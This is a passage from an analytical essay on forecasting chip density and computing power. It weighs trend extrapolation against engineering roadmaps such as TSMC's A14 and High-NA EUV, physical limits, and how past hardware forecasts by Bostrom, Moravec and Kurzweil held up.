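The more doubtful assumption is that every part of the work speeds up along with the computers. Companies need years to build a factory and months to process a wafer, however fast the researchers think. An engineering forecast would have to start with those steps.

Damien Sullivan objected to Yudkowsky's description of the historical rate as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers were already using each generation of computers to lay out and simulate the next, so the past trend included some of the feedback that was supposed to begin only when computers became researchers.

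In his reply, Yudkowsky gave up the literal scenario, writing that "the infinite continuation of the eighteen-month doubling time is not justified" and that the passage illustrated positive feedback. He still considered it a cautious case because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. On nanotechnology, he relied on Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, and said he had only a good amateur's understanding.

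Hanson answered that the scenario was the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's website, and that anyone who offered it as a lower limit on future growth had to defend it as one. He asked for technical analysis of the timing instead of "suggestive prose". Yudkowsky replied that the details were in *Singularity Analysis* and a much longer paper on designing an AI.

Hanson had the stronger argument about dates. Yudkowsky was right that nobody could extend the doubling indefinitely, but rejecting the trend did not show how faster computers would be built. Confidence that nanotechnology was possible could support a claim that faster computers would exist one day, but not a prediction of when, because no working device existed and nobody could say how to manufacture one.

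The hindcasts of 53 technologies show that people with no specialist knowledge can extend a cost trend and state its error fairly well, though specialists are most likely to have something better than the trend. Another message from that month's discussions therefore went too far when it rejected all reasoning by analogy with the past and called the argument from Moore's Law "specious" unless the person making it did research in computing.

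### When new technologies take over from old ones

The strongest opposition to the default argument comes from writers who regard exponential growth as more durable than any one technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limits. A new technology then takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. His case therefore does not rest only on transistors continuing to shrink. Three-dimensional circuits were one of his candidates to follow flat chips.

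Computing had already moved from mechanical devices and relays to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then chips. Bostrom argued that at each transition, people who knew only the old technology might have predicted that progress would stop. Not knowing which technology would come next would have been a poor reason for that prediction.

The succession also has an economic explanation. Companies look for a replacement when improving an existing product becomes expensive, because the first to switch can take customers from the rest. Computers have many parts that designers can improve, so progress on one can make up for a stall in another, as extra processor cores did after clock speeds levelled off. Each improvement also attracts new users, whose spending helps pay for the next factory.

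This theory requires a lot from the next technology. On Kurzweil's graph, computing speed grew by about 14 powers of ten during the twentieth century, across five families of technology. This averages one doubling every 2.1 years, or about 600-fold growth per family over twenty years. To stay on the curve, the next technology has to offer a similar gain and arrive on time. If that gain takes forty years instead of twenty, the doubling time is twice as long.

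Kurzweil also expected the growth rate to increase. There is little evidence of this in AI chips, whose price-performance doubled every 2 to 2.5 years between 2007 and 2025, no faster than the century's average.

Four successful changes between five families are encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the next change will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which here is 5/6, or 83%. That is probably too high, since people study computing precisely because its past changes succeeded. The rule also doesn't predict when the next change will happen.

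The broader trend can also continue while growth in one of the quantities within it slows. Total computing power kept growing after 2004, but no new technology restored the old growth in clock speed. Bostrom recommended redefining Moore's Law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because future gains might come from something other than smaller transistors. The argument that a new technology will continue the trend when an old one reaches its limits is strongest for a broad quantity like that, and weak for a narrow one such as transistor density.

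New chip technologies have usually existed as ideas or laboratory experiments well before manufacturers needed them. According to Moore, Fairchild left the idea for the flat transistor unused for a couple of years because it could not yet align four layers of masks. The replacement for the old gate insulator took about twelve years to go from the start of the search to a product, and extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than twenty. If nobody has a working candidate for a new device today, one is therefore unlikely to transform chip production within five years, but the lack of a candidate is only weak evidence about the next thirty.

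Kurzweil's theory and the default argument often lead to the same forecast. When there is no known way to sustain the trend, both still support extrapolating it, though the default argument calls for a wider error range. They differ when companies have firm plans that are slower than the trend. A forecaster who accepts Kurzweil's theory expects some other technology to make up the difference. One who uses the default argument expects this only if there is evidence of that technology and enough time to manufacture it.

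### Inside and outside views

Forecasters in other fields face the same choice between detailed knowledge and past patterns. A forecaster taking an inside view bases a prediction on how the particular thing works. One taking an outside view ignores most of those details and assumes the thing will behave like others in a similar group, called its reference class. For example, an author can estimate how long a textbook will take by adding up the time each chapter should need, which is an inside view, or by looking at how long other textbooks took, which is an outside view.

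An outside view works best when the cases in the reference class have similar causes. This is true of textbook projects, and because authors tend to underestimate the work, the record of other textbooks is usually a better guide than an author's own estimate. When people understand the causes well but have few similar cases to learn from, an inside view is better. This was true of clock speed in 2004. Engineers understood leakage and heat, but the previous thirty years of faster chips offered no example of what would happen when voltages stopped falling.

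Neither method suits some questions, such as those about a new kind of AI, which may have unfamiliar causes and no close parallel. Hanson has recommended outside views even for these cases. Yudkowsky prefers a weak inside view, which uses what is known about causes to reach broad conclusions without precise dates. Each has a fair objection to the other's method. A detailed causal story can be persuasive but wrong, and people taking an outside view can defend almost any conclusion by choosing a reference class that supports it.

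One approach is to weight several reference classes by relevance, then adjust the result for specific knowledge. Someone choosing a restaurant might combine its reviews with a friend's opinion and how much they like similar food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet, they should disregard all three for the next hour.

For transistor density over the next ten years, a forecaster could use these classes:

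| Reference class | Doubling time or growth rate | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Component counts since 1975 | 2 years | 32 times |
| Intel's density, 2002–2012 | 2.9 years | 11 times |
| Clock speed after its main cause failed | 2.4% a year | 1.3 times |

The forecaster should combine the whole range of outcomes from each class instead of averaging these figures, and change the weights after checking the causes. If there is a 20% chance that density will nearly stop growing, the forecast should show a 20% chance of growth close to 1.3 times. A company deciding whether to build a factory would not see that risk in an average of about 15 times.

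Forecasters have long combined trend extrapolation with engineering knowledge. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his prediction on both past trends and technologies under development. Combining them is reasonable if knowledge of those technologies adds information that the trend lacks.

### A decision rule

Forecasters have to choose between the trend and engineering knowledge separately for each stage, because a twenty-year forecast usually begins with chips nearly ready for production and ends with devices nobody has invented.

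| State of knowledge | Source of the date |
|---|---|
| Known route: the device works, and someone can estimate its manufacture, cost and date | The plan, adjusted for the usual delays and the chance of failure |
| Partly known route: a device works, but nobody can estimate one or more of the rest | The trend, but no earlier than the time that similar devices took to reach production |
| Unknown route: no device works | The trend with its full error range, up to any limit that someone can explain |

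When the route to further improvement is unknown or only partly known, the forecaster should first check the causes of the trend. If one of them has failed, as voltage reduction had by 2005, the forecaster should assume a slower rate by default. Moore's 1975 calculation shows how to find that rate when the growth can be split into parts.

The limit on a distant forecast may be economic. Moore noted in 1995 that chip sales had been about 0.1% of the world's output in 1986. If their growth continued, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that the industry's growth had to slow, and that money would increasingly determine how fast the technology advanced.

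When a forecast extends beyond the known engineering routes, the forecaster should continue from the last planned value, not the old trend line. Suppose that in 2026 firm plans imply a fourfold increase in density by 2032, whereas doubling every two years would have given an eightfold increase. Resuming the two-year rate from the planned value gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64 times the 2026 density by 2040, compared with 128 times on the original line. Using the higher figure would assume that the industry will recover the lost time, which the evidence on permanent shocks does not support.

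The rate after 2032 is harder to choose. The plans imply a doubling every three years, which would give a total increase of only 25-fold by 2040. This slower rate is better if the delay comes from something that will persist, such as the rising cost of machines, but the longer record is a better guide if the cause is a single late factory.

The rule is least reliable when it is unclear whether a route counts as known. CCD memories met the definition of a known route and failed anyway. A plan with three successive stages, each with an independent 80% chance of working, has only about a 51% chance of succeeding. Companies also have reasons to announce optimistic dates, and the best correction is a record of how late their earlier plans ran. That record gives an outside view based on past schedules rather than on the trend in component counts.

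Forecasters outside the industry may not see the plans, and public documents can mislead them when the targets come from the trend, as the roadmap's clock speeds did. Forecasters should treat such a document as evidence of a partly known route at most, unless it names the devices and gives evidence that they work.

Deciding how much is known also takes judgement. Someone who wants an early date can count a laboratory result as a known route, and someone who wants a late one can insist that only a finished factory counts. Writing down the standard for each category before calculating any dates makes it harder to fit the categories to a preferred date.

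A forecast based on a known engineering route can also be too late, even if the plan was sound, when an unexpected method reaches the same goal sooner. For chips, this risk is small over the next few years, because a rival device would need its own machines, materials and factories, and specialists would probably notice them. The risk is greater for longer forecasts and for software, where a new method can spread without a factory.

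## Building a forecast from known engineering stages

An engineering forecast starts with a list of stages. For each stage, the forecaster records the device, the manufacturing step that makes it, how far it has been demonstrated, the planned date, the cost and the chance of delay. Chip manufacturers publish enough about their plans up to about 2030 for an outsider to fill in most of the list.

### The stages now planned

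A transistor's gate controls a strip of silicon called the channel. When the gate sat on top of a flat channel, shortening the channel let more current leak through the side farthest from the gate. Around 2012, manufacturers began raising the channel into a fin, with the gate on three sides. They now build it as a stack of thin sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. This reduces leakage but doesn't remove the room-temperature limit that stopped voltages from falling. N2 is TSMC's first node with these transistors. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC has made N2 chips in volume since the fourth quarter of 2025, and that they made up 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

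Power and signal wires have traditionally shared the front of the chip, where they compete for space. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back. The manufacturer builds the transistors, bonds the wafer face down to a second one, removes nearly all the silicon from the back and connects the power there. *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Intel already ships chips made this way on its 18A node. TSMC's first version is A16. *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* (李) says it will be 8% to 10% denser than N2P, an improved version of the N2 node, and use 15% to 20% less power at the same speed.

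The third technology is a new printing machine. The width of the finest line a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard ones have an NA of 0.33. High-NA machines raise this to 0.55, which in principle allows lines 40% narrower. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, puts the reduction at roughly a third.

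Stacked transistors are the furthest from production. Logic circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, which manufacturers now place side by side. Putting one on top of the other could at best halve the area of a pair. Intel showed a working stack in 2020.

| Stage | State of proof in December 2026 | Production dates | Main cost | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on all sides | On sale | TSMC: since late 2025 | Dearer transistors | Known |
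| Backside power | On sale from Intel | TSMC: A16 in late 2026 or 2027, A12 in 2029 | Extra wafer processing, new chip designs | Known |
| High-NA EUV | Intel prints some layers of a laptop processor with it | Intel: 2028; TSMC: 2030 | About $380 million a machine | Known, but the cost advantage is uncertain |
| Stacked transistors | Laboratory devices | None in TSMC's plans to 2029 | Unknown | Partly known |

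Even a stage this close can have an uncertain date. TSMC planned A16 for the second half of 2026. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reported that it had slipped to 2027, and Bits&Chips' *TSMC maps dual track roadmap to 2029 with A12 A13 and N2U* gave the same year. But in August, 李 cited industry sources saying that TSMC had finished developing A16 and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. In November, Sean still gave 2026 as the target and said that A16 had earned no revenue. The dates are compatible if production starts in December and most customers receive their chips in 2027, so a forecaster should give the range instead of choosing one report.

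TSMC's next full node, A14, has had a steadier schedule. TSMC (2025) announced in April 2025 that A14 would enter production in 2028. The market research firm TrendForce reported in July 2026 that A14's transistors had reached nearly 90% of their target performance and that the date had not changed. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) describes TSMC's October earnings call, on which the company still expected trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

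### What counts as arrival

High-NA EUV shows why a forecaster has to define each milestone before dating it. Its arrival dates range from 2026 to 2030, depending on the milestone and the chipmaker. In February, Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) reported that the tools were ready for mass production, citing an executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes all commercial EUV machines. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was selling processors partly printed on the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* gives 2028 for high-volume manufacturing at Intel. ASML reports that Samsung plans to use the machines for memory chips by 2028, and gives 2030 for TSMC.

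Intel designed 18A for the older machines and can print these layers on either type, so it could have made the July chips without High-NA. The chips do show that High-NA works in a factory, with yields that match the older machines. Cutress interprets Intel's use of it as practice for later nodes that will need the finer lines. ASML (2026) counted more than a million High-NA wafers by September.

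Cost explains much of TSMC's caution. A High-NA machine costs two to three times as much as a standard one, and a single exposure costs about 2.5 times as much. Compare that with printing a fine pattern in several passes on a standard machine:

| Passes on a standard machine | Cost of those passes | Cost of one High-NA exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

On exposure costs alone, High-NA saves money only when it replaces three or more passes. A fuller estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Cutress cites, found that High-NA would become the cheaper option for most layers around 2030. TSMC also chose 2030, and its chief executive told investors that the technology would be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then.

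High-NA machines also print only half as much area at once, 429 square millimetres instead of 858. The largest AI chips are bigger than the new limit, so a manufacturer must print them in two halves and join the patterns. Larger masks would make this unnecessary. TSMC and ASML aim to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033. Large AI chips will therefore probably get the full benefit of High-NA several years after the first laptop chips made with it.

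### From the plans to a density forecast

The manufacturers' figures can now replace the trend for the years they cover. TSMC expects A14 to fit a little over 20% more logic into the same area than N2. TSMC (2026) then plans A13 for 2029, a shrunken A14 that takes up 6% less area. From N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029, logic density should therefore grow by a factor of

1.2 × (1 ÷ 0.94) = 1.28

in about four years.

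| Basis of the forecast | Growth in density, late 2025 to 2029 |
|---|---|
| TSMC's plans | 1.28 times |
| Intel's average rate for 2002–2012, doubling every 2.9 years | 2.6 times |
| Doubling every two years | 4 times |

At the planned rate, density would take about 11 years to double. Between late 2020 and late 2025, TSMC's 3 nm node raised the density of the densest chips on sale by only about 35%, which implies a similar doubling time of about 11.5 years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the plans cover only logic, while real chips also contain memory, which is shrinking more slowly. But no reasonable correction would bring either figure close to two years.

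The number of transistors in a package will grow much faster, because manufacturers are joining more silicon together. TSMC measures its packages in reticles, the largest area a standard machine can print at once. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 for 2028, enough for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory. That is 2.5 times the area. Combined with the planned density of A13, it gives

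2.5 × 1.28 = 3.2 times

as many transistors per package by 2029, or one doubling every 2.4 years. By that count, Moore's Law is nearly on schedule. A buyer would have less reason to celebrate, because 2.5 times as much silicon costs roughly 2.5 times as much to make, and produces 2.5 times as much heat unless each operation uses less energy.

The forecast after 2029 depends partly on how much stacked transistors increase density. The first fin transistors appeared in laboratories in the late 1990s and reached the market in 2012, about 13 years later. Intel demonstrated stacked transistors in 2020, so a similar delay would put them in products around 2033. Without stacking, density will be 1.9 times its 2025 level by 2035 if it keeps doubling every 11 years. Stacking could raise this to at most 3.8 times, assuming it halves the area of every circuit by then, while doubling every two years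 would give 32 times.

That range depends on the slow rate continuing, and the forecaster should widen it to allow for unannounced inventions. Such inventions are unlikely to reach production before 2029, so forecasts for the years before then should rely almost entirely on the plans.

### How late schedules run

Engineering plans can also be wrong by many years. In 2001 a consortium led by Intel demonstrated a full prototype EUV machine and expected manufacturers to use the technology by about 2005. Manufacturers did not begin using it in volume until 2019. The prototype could print chips, but its light source was far too weak to print them quickly enough to make money. ASML needed about 250 watts and did not reach that level until 2017. A forecaster in 2001 who treated the working prototype as a known route to volume production would have overlooked printing speed, the most important economic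 condition.

The fourteen-year delay did not set chip density back by fourteen years, because manufacturers kept using older machines and printed the finest patterns in several passes, at a higher cost. A delay in High-NA would not hold up A14 either, since TSMC plans to produce A14 two years before it adopts High-NA. A forecaster should therefore date a stage separately from the tools that might achieve it, because a delay in one tool matters much less when there is a workable alternative.

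Intel first planned its 10 nm node for about 2016, moved it in 2015 to the second half of 2017, and sold chips in volume only in 2019. The company had tried to raise density 2.7 times in a single node, using several passes of older lithography machines to pattern the finest layers, and too many chips came out defective. The size of that step was probably a bigger mistake than Intel's caution about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, to which Cutress attributes the delay. That caution can explain only part of the delay, because EUV was not ready for volume use in 2016 and TSMC reached a similar density without it in 2018.

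| Plan | Planned date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV in production, as of 2001 | About 2005 | 2019 | About 14 years |
| Intel 10 nm, original plan | About 2016 | 2019 | About 3 years |
| Intel 10 nm, as of 2015 | Second half of 2017 | 2019 | About 2 years |
| TSMC N2, as of 2022 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | None |
| TSMC A16, as of 2024 | Second half of 2026 | Late 2026 or 2027 | Up to about a year |

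The table overrepresents bad delays, because people remember EUV and Intel's 10 nm for how badly they went, so an average would exaggerate the usual delay. It makes more sense to compare each new technology with the most similar past cases. A14 is a second generation of a transistor that TSMC already sells, with a modest increase in density, so N2 and A16 are the closest matches. High-NA with 12-inch masks requires new machines, masks and supporting equipment from many companies, so the first EUV schedule is a more relevant warning.

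For A14, a forecaster might assign a 70% chance to 2028, 20% to a year's delay and 10% to a three-year delay like Intel's. The expected delay is

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 years

The probabilities are judgements, but the density forecast is not very sensitive to them. Even a three-year delay would change density in 2029 by less than the gap between TSMC's plans and the old trend.

These company plans are better evidence than the clock-speed tables in the old industry roadmap. They specify the device and the production year, and customers are already designing products around them. TSMC's density gains are also too far below Moore's Law for the company to have worked backwards from it. However, the announcements rarely include yields or costs.

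The roadmap's direct successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), is less reliable on dates. An earlier edition forecast lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028. A newer edition gives 2033, so the date slipped by five years in about four years. Its contributors reasonably explained that tighter circuit layouts, backside power and better packaging had reduced the need for finer lines. The IRDS is therefore useful for identifying alternatives to finer lines, but a poor guide to when a particular dimension will arrive.

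### Epoch AI's limit on GPU performance

Beyond the period the plans cover, physical limits can still set an upper bound on the forecast. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimates such a bound for graphics processors. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and measures their peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without the special circuits for AI.

The researchers began with 21 features that might explain a GPU's speed and ended with two: process size, meaning the number in the node's name, and the number of cores. Cores alone accounted for 94% of the variation in speed and process size alone for 51%. (The two overlap, since smaller transistors make room for more cores.) The model then works in four steps:

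1. Estimate how speed depends on process size and core count, using logarithms of all three.
2. Extend the historical trend in each feature.
3. Stop each feature when it reaches a physical or design limit.
4. Calculate the resulting speed, and repeat 1,000 times with different values for the trends and limits.

The researchers set a limit on process size at 0.7 nanometres, which they describe as roughly the scale of a single silicon atom. They did not assume manufacturers would reach it, and used a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres and about 95% of its probability between 0.9 and 3.2 nanometres.

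Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by making each core from fewer transistors. GPUs used for machine learning have about 2.4 million transistors per core or more, while the lowest figure in the whole dataset is 600,000. Going from 2.4 million to 600,000 would allow four times as many cores on the same number of transistors. After that, the model has no further source of growth. Its median estimate is that transistor size will reach its limit in 2030 and cores will reach theirs in 2033. It predicts that performance will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

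The weakest part of the model is its use of process size. Node names no longer match physical lengths. Epoch AI defends using them by showing that they historically tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor, but that relationship has become harder to rely on. Between the 7 nm and 2 nm nodes, the number in the name fell by a factor of 3.5, while the distance between the finest wires fell by a factor of only 1.9, from about 40 to 21 nanometres. The Belgian research institute imec's roadmap continues to a node called A5, nominally 0.5 nanometres, which the model would rule out even though its wires would be many atoms wide. Node names could therefore reach 0.7 nanometres well before any real transistor reaches the limit the researchers had in mind.

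GPUs sold since 2022 have entered the bottom of the predicted range:

| GPU | Year | Peak 32-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Processor dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 2022 | 0.83 × 10^14 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1.63 × 10^14 | 8 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 2025 | 1.05 × 10^14 | 1 |

The two single-die GPUs came out 27 months apart, and the newer one is 27% faster. Its die is also about 23% larger, so nearly all the improvement could have come from the extra area. At that pace, 32-bit speed would take six and a half years to double. This fits a trend that is levelling off, but one pair of products made on similar nodes is weak evidence, and the forecast range begins only in 2027. The MI300X gets its higher speed by combining eight processor dies, an approach the model does not include.

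For AI, the larger omission is that the forecast covers only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic with its circuits for matrix multiplication, 15 times its ordinary 32-bit speed. Google's seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip, reaches 2.3 × 10^15. These speeds match or exceed the top of Epoch AI's range. They don't contradict the forecast, but someone who used it in 2022 as a ceiling on AI hardware would have been wrong almost immediately.

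Epoch AI lists other factors that the model omits. Stacking circuits in three dimensions could raise the ceiling, but rising research costs could slow progress before the physical limit takes effect, and heat could prevent a chip from using all its transistors. The model is most useful for showing where growth would have to come from once transistors stop shrinking.

### The energy limit

Heat needs a separate estimate because it also limits chips that use low precision or many dies. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated how many operations per joule the present kind of chip could ever perform. They added up the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging the wires between them and through leakage.

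Their calculation starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature this is

k × T × ln 2 = about 3 × 10^−21 joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A practical transistor needs much more than this to switch reliably, and one arithmetic operation switches many transistors. Their central estimate for the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

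A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings. At the 1.57-year doubling time of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, chips would go from their 2023 level to the limit by about 2035, but that rate includes gains from lower precision and special circuits. In a rough comparison at fixed precision, AI chips improved by a factor of about 2.9 in the four years to 2025, doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, they would reach the limit in about 2043.

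The later date is the better guide because it does not depend on gains that run out. Neither date implies that chips will improve smoothly until they reach the limit, since progress may slow as the remaining savings become harder to find. The estimate applies only to conventional transistor circuits, not to other kinds of computer.

### Memory lags behind arithmetic

A processor cannot use its full speed unless numbers arrive quickly enough from memory. Successive generations of Google's TPUs show arithmetic pulling away:

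| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v7 (2025) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillions of operations per second | 46 | 2,300 | 50 times |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 600 | 7,370 | 12 times |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 16 | 192 | 12 times |

Dividing peak speed by bandwidth gives the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte it fetches to stay fully occupied. This number rose from 77 to 312. A program that reuses its data heavily can still keep the newer chip fully occupied, but one that performs only 77 operations per byte would run about 12 times as fast as on the older chip, a quarter of the growth in peak speed.

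The memory on the processor itself has a different problem. SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for data they need at once, has almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's 2 nm and Intel's 18A nodes raised its density by slightly less than 20% after a long period with little change. Memory occupied 44% of Google's TPU v2, which makes the effect on a whole chip easy to estimate. If the other circuits shrink to half their area and memory does not shrink at all, the chip still needs

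0.44 + 0.56 ÷ 2 = 0.72

of its former area. Density has grown by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

DRAM, which sits outside the processor, has been doubling in density only about once a decade. Manufacturers compensate for some of this by stacking finished DRAM chips beside the processor, which increases bandwidth but does little to reduce latency. They are also developing single DRAM chips with several layers of cells, which could make density grow faster again. Fetching data from DRAM also uses 350 to 700 times as much energy as a 32-bit multiplication, by one set of estimates from the mid-2010s. Better arithmetic circuits therefore save little energy in a program that spends most of its energy moving data.

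### A forecaster's review after four years

The 2021 essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, which treated trends as a baseline, also made an engineering case for further progress. According to Epoch AI's summary, it argued that transistor density could probably improve another 20 to 100 times, depending on how well manufacturers could stack circuits. The forecaster who wrote it checked its claims four years later.

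Density growth was disappointing. At the time of the review, the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than those of 2020, although 2 nm chips were about to appear. The forecaster concluded that the evidence favoured people who thought Moore's Law was in trouble, and regretted missing how serious the stall in SRAM would become. DRAM had done slightly better than expected. Specialised circuits had improved the performance of AI chips so much that it was impossible to isolate the contribution of denser transistors. The forecaster had also expected companies to spend far more on computing if the technology required it, and they did.

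A 20-fold or 100-fold improvement may still be physically possible, but a forecaster can infer little from that about how much progress engineers will make in the next four years.

The most useful admission concerned new kinds of memory. In 2021 several seemed promising, and the forecaster took comfort in having so many candidates for one job. Most have since faded, including 3D XPoint, which Intel had already brought to market. The calculation behind that comfort is sensitive to the success rate. With ten independent candidates that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

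1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

If each candidate has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 26%. The candidates are also seldom independent, because they all have to compete on cost with ordinary DRAM, which manufacturers keep improving.

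## Turning a hardware trend into a date for AI

A forecast of computing power gives no date for AI until someone adds an estimate of how much computing power AI needs. Forecasters have usually estimated the computation needed, extrapolated the hardware, and read off the year when the hardware becomes sufficient. If computers now perform C_now operations per second, AI needs C_need, and T is the doubling time, the wait is

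T × log₂(C_need ÷ C_now)

Because the date depends on the logarithm of C_need, even a large error in C_need shifts it relatively little when the doubling time is short. A tenfold underestimate delays the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 3.3 years at a doubling time of 12 months and five years at 18 months. If the trend slows to a doubling every 30 months, the same error delays the date by more than eight years. The formula also assumes that someone will know what program to run once the machine exists.

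### Bostrom's 1997 dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. For his upper estimate of the brain's computing power, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result from 2.5 × 10^17 to 10^17. The lower estimate, 10^14, came from Moravec, who had worked out how much computing a robot needs to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain.

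The upper case requires

log₂(10^17 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12)) = 16.0 doublings

or 16 years at 12 months each and 24 years at 18 months. That gives about 2014 and 2022, but Bostrom wrote 2015 and 2024. He may have used the unrounded product, which is 17.3 doublings away and gives exactly his dates. In the lower case he wrote 2004 and 2008, and the formula gives 2004 and 2007.

| Operations per second | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | First machine to reach it |
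|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2007 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^17 | 2014 | 2022 | Summit, 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 | Fugaku, 2020 |

The last column uses measured speed on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. By theoretical peak speed, China's Sunway TaihuLight passed 10^17 in 2016. On either measure, every machine arrived between the two forecast dates. From 1997 to 2020, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months.

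Part of that growth came from bigger budgets. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom said the figure to watch was how much computing power about $100 million could buy. The American supercomputer Frontier, which reached 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second in 2022, cost about $600 million. That is roughly 1.8 × 10^17 per $100 million, so even on this stricter measure, hardware that met his rounded upper estimate existed by 2022.

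The same postscripts allow a small comparison between the trend and a company's plan. In 2000, IBM expected its Blue Gene project to deliver more than 10^15 operations per second in about 2005. By October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, about a quarter of that. Bostrom's two doubling times give a range of 0.6 × 10^14 to 3.5 × 10^14 for that month, which includes the actual speed, so in this case the trend was more accurate than IBM's plan.

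Bostrom's forecast was a good one for hardware, but it was not quite a forecast of AI. He thought researchers might need another ten years to get access to machines of that class. They would also need to understand the brain well enough to imitate its learning, and his "wild guess" for that was fifteen years. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50%. Nobody had human-level AI in 2005 or in 2018, so anyone who read the hardware dates as AI dates was wrong.

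Bostrom expected hardware to matter so much because he, like Moravec, thought a lack of computing power explained why AI had stalled. In the mid-1960s AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers. By the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations, and this thousandfold fall in budgets had cancelled the gain in computing per dollar, so leading programs ran at about a million instructions per second for decades. If hardware had held the field back, faster machines should get it moving again. This explanation of the stall is plausible, but it doesn't show that better hardware would be enough on its own.

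The computing power required was also hard to estimate. In 2005 a Swiss project called Blue Brain set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. With the 10^11 neurons he had assumed in 1997, the figure is ten times higher. The estimates therefore range from 10^14 to 10^20, and if computing power doubles every 15 months, getting from the lowest to the highest takes 25 years.

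### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec's first forecast, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, put the brain at 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. This implies the price falls by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, so price-performance doubles every 18 months.

Both machines arrived earlier than predicted. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a supercomputer that ran at 10^13 operations per second and cost about $5 million. In 2020 Microsoft and Sony released $499 game consoles with peak speeds slightly above 10^13 operations per second.

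People disagree about what Moravec predicted about AI itself. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) contains an imaginary conversation in which Moravec forecasts "strong AI" for around 2010. In the comments below the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable, because 2010 was only the date for the $10 million machine. His impression was that Moravec expected the main effects between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, checked the book, where Moravec puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, and expects machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. The lack of strong AI in 2010 therefore shouldn't count against Moravec's forecast, and 2028 has not yet arrived.

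By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 operations per second, and he expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach it in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025, performs 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. It cost $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 dollars. The forecast was close, although that price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

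Kurzweil's hardware forecast did much worse. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16. He then set out when that much computing, and ten billion times as much, would become affordable:

| Computing power | Price | Year | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 | |
| One human brain | 1 cent | 2037 | 10 months |
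| Ten billion human brains | $1,000 | 2049 | 9 months |
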